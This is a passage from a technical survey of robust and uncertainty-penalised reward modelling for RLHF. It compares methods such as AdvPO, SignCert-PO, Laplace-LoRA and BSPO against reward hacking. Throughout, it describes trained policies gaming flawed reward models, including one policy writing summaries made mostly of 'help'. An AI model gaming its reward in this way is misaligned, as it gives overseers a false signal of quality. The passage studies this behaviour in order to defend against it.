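This is lowest when v is zero, even if the target is noisy. So if v is large, training has not yet reduced it for responses of that kind. Those responses may be unfamiliar, but v isn't an estimate of how wrong the mean is likely to be.

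Training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks, which covered tasks such as arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. Yan and colleagues partly attribute the benefit of the lowest score to its narrower range, which brings training closer to the harmless case of a constant reward. To test this, they replaced all the heads' scores with random noise. Performance fell least with a constant reward, more with the lowest of the random scores, and most with a single random score.

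But narrowing alone can't explain the benchmark results. For independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest and highest of five scores each have a standard deviation of 0.67. The average varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.45, yet in Yan and colleagues' experiments training on the average also tended to reduce performance after 800 steps. The advantage of the lowest score must therefore come at least partly from which responses it marks down. Yan and colleagues compared their heads with a single reward model and with other ways of combining the same heads, so the results don't show what separate backbones would have added.

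### Low-rank adapters

An adapter lets members differ throughout the network without copying it. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so the correction has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Unlike a separate head, an adapter can change the features, so two members may distinguish responses that have identical features in the pretrained backbone.

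Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that adapters with different random initial values still gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates. They suspected that the adapters were too similar, because each learned only a small change to the same network. Their remedy is to stack the A matrices of all the members and reward the ratio

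nuclear norm / Frobenius norm.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose five members each have eight perpendicular rows of length 1. If all five use the same rows, the stack has eight singular values of √5, and the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is 2.83. If all 40 rows are perpendicular, the stack has 40 singular values of 1 and the ratio is 6.32. Maximising the ratio therefore pushes the members to respond to different combinations of inputs.

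Different matrices don't guarantee usefully different scores. B might cancel the differences in A, or the members might differ on harmless details while all giving lists higher scores. Individual members may also be implausible, because Zhai and colleagues apply the preference loss to the members' average score, so each member needn't fit the data. If one member gives the preferred response an advantage of 3 and another gives it −1, their average of 1 still ranks the pair correctly. Worst-member scoring would then include a reward model that ranks the pair contrary to the data.

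During policy training, Zhai and colleagues compare the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores with its average over earlier responses, then subtract a multiple of it from the mean score. They tested the method on summaries, using a policy with 1.3 billion parameters and a reward model with 350 million, and on dialogue, where both models had seven billion. They report that the diversified ensemble measured uncertainty effectively and that the penalty was key to limiting reward hacking.

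### A Gaussian posterior over adapter weights

A few adapters can reveal uncertainty only in the directions in which they happen to differ. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, instead train one adapter and estimate a whole distribution around it. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, extends the Laplace approximation described earlier from the head to all the adapter weights. If g is the gradient of a network's output with respect to those weights and Σ is their posterior covariance, the output has variance

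Λ = gᵀΣg.

Subtracting k√Λ from a response's score therefore gives the worst-case score over an ellipsoid of radius k in the adapter's parameters.

A network with seven billion parameters and rank-8 adapters has roughly 6 million adapter weights, so the full covariance matrix would have about 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues approximate it separately for each layer, as a combination of two smaller matrices, one of which they compress further. Fitting the approximation added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning. Scoring still needs a gradient for every response. At two bytes per number, 256 adapter gradients take about 3 gigabytes, compared with the 512 gigabytes calculated earlier for a full network of one billion parameters.

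They compared a posterior over all the adapter weights with one restricted to the output layer. The tests used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters on six multiple-choice or true/false tasks, so they measure general calibration and not reward-model error. The main measure was the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, which is high when a model is confidently wrong. In one set of tests, they chose the strength of the prior from the training data. In the other, they tuned it on held-out examples. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives:

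| Method | Prior chosen from training data | Prior tuned on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| Three adapters, averaged | 1.33 | Not tested |
| Posterior over the last layer | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Posterior over all layers | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The wider scope looks far better when the prior is chosen from the training data, but most of the difference disappeared once each method had a tuned prior. The tuned last layer had a lower calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on three of the six tasks. Tuning may not account for the whole change, because the second set of tests also used less training data and a different stopping point. The result still fits the earlier argument that poorly matched radii can exaggerate the difference between scopes. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a single tuned constant, which involves no posterior, scored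 0.60.

Calibration on familiar questions is a weak test of which parameters to treat as uncertain, because reward hacking moves the policy away from the training data. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on elementary science questions and tested it on other fields, using the prior chosen from the training data. On computer science, the calibration error was 34 percentage points for standard fine-tuning, 30 for the last-layer posterior and 16 for the all-layer posterior. On law, the figures were 35, 34 and 25. The all-layer posterior reduced overconfidence the most, but the model remained badly overconfident.

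In work on Bayesian reward models, the same group applied the all-layer version to best-of-n selection. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on labels from a seven-billion-parameter gold model, and used it to choose among up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as the number of candidates grew. Subtracting either k√Λ or kΛ from the reward improved results considerably. The penalty had more effect at higher n, where selection favours unusual responses.

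The variance penalty kΛ did slightly better, especially at smaller n, possibly because the scores for each prompt include an undetermined constant. Suppose uncertainty about this constant adds 9 to the variance of every response's score, and two responses would otherwise have variances of 1 and 4. Their variances become 10 and 13, so their variance penalties still differ by 3k. But their standard deviations differ by only 0.44 instead of 1, so the standard-deviation penalty separates them less.

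An ensemble of these reward models with ordinary mean scoring also beat the single model by a wide margin, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. To combine them, Yang and colleagues assume that the members' errors are independent. The standard deviation of the mean is then

(1/m) √(Σ Λ_i),

where Λ_i is the variance from member i. With five equally uncertain members, this is 45% of a single member's standard deviation. But the members start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels. If their errors were entirely shared, averaging would not reduce the uncertainty at all, and the formula would understate it by a factor of 2.2.

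## One worst case for all responses or one for each

Training against one worst case shared by all responses can produce a different policy from training against a separate worst case for each response, even when only the reward model's head may vary. Zhang and colleagues recommend AdvPO's shared head as the less conservative option. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their separate worst cases are more conservative, but their method beat AdvPO in all six of their main comparisons.

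### The price of separate adversaries

Let g be the difference between a response's features and those of a reference answer, and let the head vary within an ellipsoid of radius b. As before, the largest drop the adversary can cause in a quantity with gradient g is b‖g‖, where ‖g‖ here means √(gᵀM⁻¹g). A shared adversary attacks the policy's average gain, whose gradient is the average of g. Separate adversaries attack each response in turn, and the policy pays the average of the individual drops:

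shared penalty = b‖E[g]‖, separate penalty = b E[‖g‖].

The length of an average vector is never more than the average of the vectors' lengths, so the shared penalty is never larger than the separate one. This is Zhang and colleagues' lemma. The shared penalty is also never larger when the heads are not linear, because separate adversaries can all pick the same head, and any other choice can only lower the total further.

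The two penalties are equal when every g points the same way, and they can differ greatly when g varies across responses. If the average of g has length 1 and individual responses scatter around it by about 5 in many unrelated directions, the shared penalty is b and the separate one is about 5.1b. Zhang and colleagues present the lemma as a comparison with ensemble methods, which penalise each response for the disagreement between reward models. Their proof, however, computes both penalties from the same ellipsoid. An actual ensemble has a different uncertainty set and its own coefficient, so the proof doesn't show how AdvPO ranks against one.

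The extreme case is a pair of responses with opposite features, g and −g. Suppose the fitted head gives the first a gain of 1 over the reference and the second a gain of −1, and the adversary can move either score by up to 2. The policy produces the first response with probability p.

| p | Fitted gain | Worst case, shared head | Worst case, separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
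| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

At p = 0.5 the shared penalty is zero, because any head that overrates one response underrates the other by the same amount. The separate penalty is 2 at every p, so it doesn't affect the choice of p, and training against separate worst cases leads to p = 1, as training on the fitted model would. Training against the shared worst case leads to p = 0.5, where the gain is 0 whichever head is right. The separate penalty never gives a higher estimate of a policy's value than the shared penalty does, but training with it leads to the policy that could lose a point.

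Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse both forms for a linear head with a KL penalty. Under the shared form, the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most 2b‖E[g]‖, with high probability, where g is now calculated for the comparison policy. If the reference vector is the average feature vector of an existing policy, the bound for that policy is zero. The trained policy is then at least as good on the KL-penalised objective, however poorly the data cover the existing policy. Under the separate form, the bound is 2b E[‖g‖] minus a KL term. E[‖g‖] is positive for an existing policy whose responses vary, so this bound may not guarantee that the trained policy is at least as good.

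The separate form lowers each response's reward by a fixed formula, so developers can use it with an unmodified PPO, a practical advantage that Xiong and colleagues also point out. AdvPO, by contrast, has to estimate the policy's average features before it can find the worst head.

Researchers in robust sequential decision-making have debated the same choice for longer. They call an uncertainty set rectangular if the adversary can choose independently in each state. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, argue that researchers assume rectangularity only for computational convenience and that it can make a policy far too cautious. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) says that the sets that make the best use of limited data often aren't rectangular, although the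 resulting problems are NP-hard in general. That difficulty comes from uncertainty about transitions between states, so it doesn't arise for a reward model's head, where the shared worst case has an exact formula.

### SignCert-PO

Ono and colleagues apply separate adversaries to the advantage instead of the score, in a method called SignCert-PO (sign-certified policy optimisation). If a response has a positive advantage, its adversary lowers that advantage as far as the ball allows. If the advantage is negative, its adversary raises it. With h_j − h̄ as the response's deviation from the group's average features, the results are

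A_j − ε‖h_j − h̄‖ for a positive advantage, and A_j + ε‖h_j − h̄‖ for a negative one.

Both equal A_j(1 − ε/Δ_j), where Δ_j is the sign-preservation radius, the size of the smallest change to the head that flips the advantage's sign. A response keeps half its advantage if its radius is 2ε, drops out of the update if its radius is ε, and has its advantage reversed if its radius is ε/2.

The algorithm adds little to ordinary training. The policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model computes their features and scores. The algorithm uses these to calculate every advantage and radius, sets ε to a chosen quantile of the radii in the whole batch, multiplies each advantage by its weight, and takes the usual policy step. Responses with a radius below ε get negative weights, which Ono and colleagues neither clip at zero nor rescale within a group. The method does not need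 the reward model's training data. On Pythia 1B, a step took 7.5 seconds, the same as for Dr.GRPO, compared with 10.9 seconds for AdvPO.

In this example, a group of four responses has two features, directness and padding. The true head is (1, −0.1), but the fitted head is (1, 0.5), so it wrongly rewards padding. The quantile across the batch gives ε = 0.6.

| Response | Deviation from group average | Fitted advantage | Radius | Weight | Adjusted advantage | True advantage |
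|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | (0, −3) | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | −3.5 | 1.11 | 0.46 | −1.6 | −2.9 |

The fitted model would reinforce the padded Response 2 and suppress the concise Response 3. SignCert-PO corrects both signs and keeps the other two.

The example depends on the fitted head giving padding a small weight. For a linear head, the radius equals ‖w‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between the deviation and w, so the length of the deviation doesn't affect it. A response has a small radius if its advantage comes from a large amount of a feature with a small weight. If the fitted head were (0.5, 1) instead, weighting padding more than directness, Response 1 would have a radius of 0.5 and Response 2 a radius of 1. With the same ε, SignCert-PO would then suppress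 the direct answer and reinforce the padded one.

Ono and colleagues show that the same derivation works with the Laplace ellipsoid, where the radius becomes the advantage divided by its posterior standard deviation. That version would treat the reward for padding as uncertain if the training pairs rarely differed in padding, whatever weight the head had learned for it. It requires the preference data, but their method is designed to work without that data.

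Negative weights also make a large update reverse direction when an advantage crosses zero. With ε = 0.6 and a deviation of length 3, an advantage of 0.01 becomes −1.79, and an advantage of −0.01 becomes +1.79. When the uncertainty set includes heads that disagree on the sign of a response's advantage, the best worst case for that response alone comes from taking no step, which means giving it a weight of zero.

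Reversal does harm in the earlier pair with opposite features. If other prompts in the batch set ε at twice that pair's radius, every advantage gets a weight of −1. Without a KL penalty, training then moves all the probability to the second response, whose worst-case gain is −3. The method treats doubt about the first response as evidence for the second, even though the same error in the head would affect both. Clipping the weights at zero would leave the policy unchanged.

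Using a separate adversary for each response also doesn't account for how one badly overrated response can raise the group average and lower the other responses' advantages, a limitation Ono and colleagues acknowledge. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) addresses this by giving responses with unreliable scores less weight in the average. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 2, 1 and an inflated 3, leaving the inflated score out of the average raises the second-best response's advantage from −0.25 to 0, so training no longer pushes that response down.

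### The zero-sum obstacle

An obvious way to share the adversary within a group is to let it minimise the sum of the advantages. Ono and colleagues show why this fails. For any head w′,

Σ_j A_j(w′) = w′·Σ_j (h_j − h̄) = 0,

because deviations from an average sum to zero. In the table of four responses, the deviations add up to (0, 0). Every head gives the adversary the same total, so no head is worse than any other and the minimisation provides no training signal.

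The paper concludes that each response needs its own adversary, but the obstacle applies only to the plain sum. The appendix describes a shared adversary that lowers the total of the positive advantages and raises the total of the negative ones. The paper leaves this alternative to future work because it couples the responses and requires a joint optimisation.

For a linear head, that optimisation has a short solution. Let v be the sum of the deviations of the responses with positive advantages. The deviations of the rest must sum to −v, so the head that does most damage to the first total is also the one that does most damage to the second:

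w_shared = ŵ − ε v/‖v‖.

Each advantage then changes by −ε(h_j − h̄)·v/‖v‖. In the example, v = (3, 4) and has length 5.

| Response | Fitted advantage | Separate heads, ε = 0.6 | Shared head, ε = 0.6 | Shared head, ε = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −3.5 | −1.6 | −1.94 | −1.45 |

At the same ε, the shared adversary moves the four advantages by a total of 6.0, compared with 7.9 for the separate adversaries. It nearly removes Responses 2 and 3 from the update but doesn't reverse them. Raising the shared adversary's ε to 0.79 makes the totals equal, and the shared head then corrects the signs of both responses' advantages, as the separate adversaries do. The shared advantages still sum to zero, as they must when one reward model produces them all, but the separate ones sum to −0.5, so no single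 head could have produced them.

The two versions differ more when the favoured responses are unusual in different ways. If the only two responses with positive advantages have deviations of (1, 5) and (1, −5), v is (2, 0). Separate adversaries reduce each advantage by 5.1ε, but the shared one reduces each by only ε, because any change to the head's weight on the second feature that lowers one advantage raises the other.

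### Whether a shared adversary treats all responses alike

Ono and colleagues have another argument against sharing. They consider a single head that minimises the policy's expected reward, as AdvPO does, and show that the policy gradient becomes

ordinary gradient − ε ∇‖E[h]‖.

They describe the second term as a single direction shared by all responses, and infer that a response whose ranking is secure "receives the same penalty" as one whose ranking could be flipped by a small change.

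The inference doesn't follow. Let u be the average feature vector divided by its length. Expanding the second term gives

∇‖E[h]‖ = E[(h·u) ∇log π(y | x)].

The direction u is the same for every response, but h·u varies, so the score of response j falls by ε h_j·u and its advantage falls by ε(h_j − h̄)·u. The theorem behind AdvPO contains the same kind of factor, which also includes the data matrix M_D and the reference responses.

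In the example with four responses, if the average features are (3, 4), the global adversary happens to choose the same head as the shared adversary above. With ε = 0.6, it lowers the advantage of Response 2 by 1.92 and that of Response 1 by 1.08, and it raises the advantages of Responses 3 and 4. In general, the change to an advantage under a shared head equals the change under a separate head times the cosine of the angle between the response's deviation and the shared direction.

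The criticism is still partly right. The policy's average features determine the shared direction, and they may be unrelated to the responses whose advantages have uncertain signs. If the average features were (5, 0), the adversary would attack only directness. Responses 2 and 3 differ from the group only in padding, so their advantages would not change and would still have the wrong signs.

Gadot and colleagues reach a similar result when the adversary changes the scores themselves. Let the policy produce response y with probability d(y), and let the vector of all the scores move by a Euclidean distance of at most α. The worst case then lowers the score of y by

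α d(y)/‖d‖.

For three responses with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α = 1, the worst case lowers the scores by 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15. The reductions are largest for the responses the policy produces most often, so a policy that concentrates on a few responses faces a harsher worst case. The reductions are equal only if the uncertainty set limits the largest change to any one score instead of the total distance.

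Ono and colleagues also tested the global adversary on a small problem with eight actions and six features. The fitted and true heads both have a weight of 1 on each of the first three features. On each of the other three, the fitted head has a weight of 0.4 and the true head has −0.1. Two actions use only these three features, and they have the highest advantages under the fitted model. Dr.GRPO converged on these two actions, and the true reward collapsed. The global adversary prevented part of the loss at the best of 20 radii, and SignCert-PO achieved the highest true reward.

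Their implementation of the global adversary multiplies each action's correction by the projection of that action's feature deviation onto the shared direction, so it doesn't apply a uniform penalty either. The problem also suits SignCert-PO, because the misleading features have small fitted weights, so the actions that exploit them have small radii. The global adversary had neither the reference responses nor the data-based ellipsoid that AdvPO uses.

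They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles fail when every member rewards the same superficial feature. That evidence concerns a different problem, since ensemble penalties already treat each response separately and failed because the members agreed.

### Benchmark comparisons

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of sharing one worst case across responses while keeping the same parameters uncertain. They compared AdvPO with a method that uses the same head-based uncertainty but subtracts it from each response's reward separately. The reward models were trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses once in each order, and three people decided by majority when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives AdvPO's win and loss rates; the remaining comparisons were ties.

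| AdvPO against | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties, same uncertainty | 36.0% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

AdvPO beat separate penalties on both datasets, but it also used reference responses. On TL;DR, AdvPO without references lost to the full version by 57 points, the same margin as ordinary PPO, while separate penalties lost by 37. Margins between different pairs don't have to add up, but these suggest that the references, rather than the shared worst case, produced much of the gain on that dataset. On Anthropic HH the order was reversed, with AdvPO without references losing by 6 points and separate penalties by 11.5. The tests used only 200 prompts for Anthropic HH and 100 for TL;DR, so the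 smaller differences could be chance.

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with four alternatives on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of everyday instructions. They used language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained policy's response higher than the dataset's reference response.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
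|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Three-model ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

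SignCert-PO's clearest successes are on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, where it leads AdvPO by 13 points, and on AlpacaFarm with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where it leads the ensemble by 10. Gemma 3 27B, a judge from a different model family, ranked the five trained Pythia policies in the same order as the gold model that labelled the preference data, with 43.7% for SignCert-PO and 25.1% for AdvPO, so the Pythia result doesn't depend on that gold model. An ensemble of three full-size reward models scored 5.9%, so the ensemble's poor result isn't due to its smaller reward models.

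SignCert-PO's lead is narrow with larger models. With Pythia 2.8B, it beats AdvPO by 2.9 points, but its standard deviation across seeds is 4.2, and AdvPO's figure comes from a single run. With Qwen2.5 3B, it beats Dr.GRPO by 1.3 points on TL;DR, where Dr.GRPO's standard deviation is 2.3. In a single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, SignCert-PO scored 89.0% and Dr.GRPO scored 87.3%. Ono and colleagues suggest that smaller reward models become inaccurate sooner during training, so a robust method has more to correct.

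With Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, SignCert-PO did no better than Dr.GRPO, and BSPO (behaviour-supported policy optimisation) beat both by more than 11 points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced BSPO, which uses no uncertainty set over reward models. BSPO trains one network to predict both the score and the next token of responses in the preference data. A token is unsupported if this network gives it almost no probability in its context, and BSPO assigns such tokens the lowest possible value. Other tokens keep their values unless the policy is likely to follow them with an unsupported one.

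The idea rests on a difference in the reward model's accuracy between supported and unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues paired responses from a training run with responses from the initial policy and checked how often the reward model's choice agreed with a gold model's. It agreed 75.9% of the time when the responses contained only supported tokens, and 58.1% of the time when they contained unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues criticise KL penalties, ensembles and uncertainty penalties for also distorting the rewards of familiar responses. But BSPO's results are uneven. With Qwen2.5 3B it scored 63.1% on TL;DR, nearly 27 points below Dr.GRPO.

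The implementations and tuning used in the comparison limit what it can establish about AdvPO and BSPO. Ono and colleagues found no public code for either method, so they wrote their own versions. Their description of AdvPO doesn't mention reference responses, which made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts. A developer has no gold model, so the figures show what each method can achieve with ideal tuning. They tried six quantiles for SignCert-PO, four radii for AdvPO and three thresholds for BSPO, which gave SignCert-PO slightly more chances to do well by luck.

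### Where the caution falls

Zhang and colleagues argue that a less conservative objective should train a better policy, and the lemma shows that the shared objective is less conservative. SignCert-PO is more conservative than its shared counterpart, yet it beat AdvPO in all six settings. These results conflict only if conservatism is a single quantity and reducing it improves the policy.

The lemma compares two estimates of the same policy's value at the same radius. Training depends on the differences between responses' scores, which can behave quite differently from the value estimate. Subtracting 100 from the score of every response to a prompt would make the estimate far too pessimistic without changing any advantage. In the pair with opposite features, separate penalties lowered the estimate by 2 at every p and did not affect the policy.

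The four responses show the same thing for advantages, whose absolute values sum to 10. Halving every advantage removes 5 points from that total but corrects no signs, so it mainly slows training. Changing only Responses 2 and 3, the two with the wrong sign, by the amounts SignCert-PO chose takes 4.2 points and corrects both signs.

Reward penalties and SignCert-PO can both use a separate worst case for each response, but a penalty uses the worst case for the score, while SignCert-PO uses the worst case for the sign of the update. They can therefore move the same advantage in opposite directions. Suppose a response has an advantage of −1 and its score is more uncertain than the others in its group. A penalty on its reward pushes the advantage further below zero, while SignCert-PO moves it towards zero or past it.

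AdvPO and SignCert-PO differ in more than whether responses share a worst case. AdvPO uses the training data to measure distance and finds the worst case for the policy's gain over a reference, whereas SignCert-PO uses a plain ball and finds the worst case for each advantage. A version of SignCert-PO that ignored the head's geometry and set each weight from the size of the advantage alone scored 54.3% on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, compared with 47.0% for AdvPO. More than half of SignCert-PO's lead in that setting therefore remains without any worst-case head. The effect of sharing could be tested directly by running the shared adversary from the zero-sum discussion with the same ball and a separately tuned ε. This would need only the features that SignCert-PO already computes.

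## What experiments show about excessive caution

A robust method can produce a policy with a poor gold score if its uncertainty set is too large or too small, so a low win rate doesn't show that the method was too cautious. The proxy score and the policy's distance from its starting point help to tell the two failures apart.

### Telling caution from hacking

| Outcome | Distance from the starting policy | Proxy score | Gold score |
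|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive caution | Small | Low | Low |
| Reward hacking | Large | High | Low |
| Successful training | Moderate or large | High | High |

Under excessive caution, the policy usually changes little, so its gold score stays near the initial value. A badly chosen worst case can also make the policy worse than it was at the start. In the earlier AdvPO example, a policy could raise its worst-case reward by dropping every citation, even though its fitted reward fell by 3 points. The proxy and gold scores may then fall together, whereas in reward hacking the proxy score rises.

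Experiments by Ono and colleagues show that a final win rate can be misleading. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, the policy's win rate rose from 15.7% to 55.8% during ordinary Dr.GRPO training, then fell to 21.0% by the end. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score fell, so the failure was reward hacking. The starting and final win rates alone would wrongly suggest that the policy had barely learned.

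The best point of a run is also a fairer measure of caution than the end of the run. SignCert-PO finished at 60.0% and reached 62.1% at its best. Its lead over Dr.GRPO is 39 points at the end of training but about 6 points when each run is taken at its best, so most of the final lead reflects protection against training for too long. An over-cautious method would have a lower peak than unprotected training, as the standard worst-case method did in Wang and colleagues' comparison with PPO. By that standard, SignCert-PO was not too cautious in this setting, at least with the radius Ono and colleagues chose.

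The policy trained with the three-model ensemble finished with a win rate of 6.1%, less than half its starting rate of 15.7%. A policy too cautious to change would have stayed near its starting rate, so this one had clearly changed. For one Reddit post, by a teenager who didn't know how to turn down a girl, it wrote a summary made up largely of the word "help". The win rate alone can't show whether the policy was exploiting high scores or retreating to text on which the three reward models agreed.

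A small KL divergence is a sign of excessive caution only if better policies exist further from the dataset. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, the conference version of their paper on PET, Xu and colleagues object that a KL penalty excludes policies far from the dataset. But in their own summarisation tests, policies with divergences of 9 and 114 had almost the same win rate.

### The evidence against full-parameter sets

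Ono and colleagues claim that a single worst case treats all responses alike. As support, they write that Zhang and colleagues tried an uncertainty set over all the reward model's parameters and observed overly pessimistic corrections. If so, that would be direct experimental evidence for restricting the set to the head.

Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment in their published paper or its appendices. They write down a worst case over all the parameters, call the minimisation intractable, and switch to the head before training any policy. In the main text of their preprint, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, they start from the head and don't test a full-parameter set either. The observation may come from elsewhere, such as peer review, since Zhang and colleagues added at least one experiment at a reviewer's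 suggestion and may have discussed others. But Ono and colleagues cite only the paper.

Zhang and colleagues warn about excessive pessimism but attribute it to other causes. The first is a large radius b, which is needed for a higher probability that the set contains the true head but can make the policy learn poorly. The others are the lack of reference responses and the use of a separate penalty for each response. All of these can occur when only the head is uncertain.

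Neither group tested whether a full-parameter set with a tuned radius would still be too cautious. The case against full-parameter sets therefore rests on the extra computation they require and on the theoretical arguments given earlier, and those arguments are much weaker once developers tune the radius by experiment.

PET presumably updates the whole reward model, and its results are some evidence that doing so need not make training too cautious. The policy trained with it moved far from its starting point and scored slightly better than one trained with the usual method. But the pessimistic reward model stayed close to the fitted one, so the result applies only to treating many parameters as uncertain while allowing small changes from the fitted model.

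### Choosing AdvPO's radius

Zhang and colleagues tune AdvPO's radius without a gold model, trying values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b². The average uncertainty of the policy's responses should level off late in training, which they take as a sign that the policy isn't hacking the reward. To guard against excessive caution, they also check every 100 steps that the average reward on held-out prompts is high.

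The procedure replaces the gold score in the diagnosis above with the uncertainty estimate. It works only if uncertainty rises when the policy exploits an error, which may not happen if the error is in the backbone. Held-out prompts don't solve this problem, because the same reward model scores the responses.

This tuning worked in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that used a gold model and no KL penalty. PPO's proxy score kept rising after its gold score had begun to fall. AdvPO kept a high gold score at a small KL divergence, so its limited movement was not a sign of excessive caution at the chosen radius.

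The comparisons with human preferences are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues selected the final PPO and AdvPO policies by different rules. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. These experiments had no gold model, so the reward was presumably the learned one. Selecting by learned reward favours the checkpoints that exploit that reward most, so part of AdvPO's advantage over PPO may come from a better stopping rule.

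AdvPO's implementation also weakens the link between a larger radius and smaller updates. Zhang and colleagues note that subtracting a penalty from the reward can act like a lower learning rate, so they scale the corrected reward back to the average size of the original. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3, and the correction subtracts 2 from each. The average falls from 4 to 2, so rescaling doubles the corrected scores of 3 and 1 to 6 and 2. Subtraction alone would leave the gap between the responses at 2, but rescaling increases it to 4. More pessimism could therefore produce larger updates unless a later step normalises the advantages.

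### AdvPO with and without reference responses

Reference responses change the baseline for AdvPO's worst case but not which parameters may vary. On TL;DR, the full method won 74% of comparisons against the version without references and lost 17%. This suggests that even when only the reward head's parameters may vary, the method can be too cautious if its baseline is poor. The preprint, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, contains two further comparisons that Zhang and colleagues left out of the published version. The table converts the relevant results into wins and losses.

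| Comparison | What differs | Anthropic HH, 200 prompts | TL;DR, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | References | 73–61 | 74–17 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | Worst case | 71–50 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO without references against PPO | Worst case | 72–58 | 45–39 |
| AdvPO without references against separate penalties | Sharing one worst case | 57–45 | 52–45 |

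The worst case appears to help when both methods use references. AdvPO then won 126 comparisons and lost 89 across the two datasets, a gap so large that it would occur in only about one in 70 such tests if the methods were equally good. When neither method used references, AdvPO won 117 comparisons against PPO and lost 97, a gap that chance would produce about one time in five. The head-only worst case therefore brought a clear gain only when Zhang and colleagues measured it against good answers.

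Comparing AdvPO without references with separate penalties is the cleanest test of sharing one worst case, because both methods use the same head-based uncertainty and neither uses references. AdvPO won by 109 to 90, a difference that could easily be chance. AdvPO also won the published comparison on TL;DR, by 67% to 30%, but that result looks much more decisive because AdvPO had the references there.

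The 74–17 result may not be due only to excessive caution, because the references also seem to help PPO, which has no uncertainty set. AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 57 points on TL;DR but beat PPO with references by only 16. Subtracting the score of a fixed answer to the same prompt doesn't change which policy is best, but it may make training easier by removing differences in the general level of scores between prompts. This could account for part of AdvPO's improvement.

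Adding references to an ensemble of three reward models, each with three billion parameters, brought no such gain. On TL;DR, AdvPO beat the ensemble by 57 points whether or not the ensemble used references. On Anthropic HH, its margin was 12.5 points against the original ensemble and 16.5 against the one with references. The benefit of references therefore depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues don't report the KL divergence or proxy score for these runs of AdvPO without references, which would show whether its policy had moved too little.

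Their other results suggest that the quality of the uncertainty estimate matters at least as much as whether the worst case is shared. They compared AdvPO with two ensembles that penalise each response separately, one of five adapters and one of three full models with seven billion parameters each. AdvPO beat the adapters by 46.5 points on Anthropic HH and 68 on TL;DR, but the full models by only 7.4 and 27. If separate penalties were the main cause of poor performance, the two ensembles should have lost by more similar margins.

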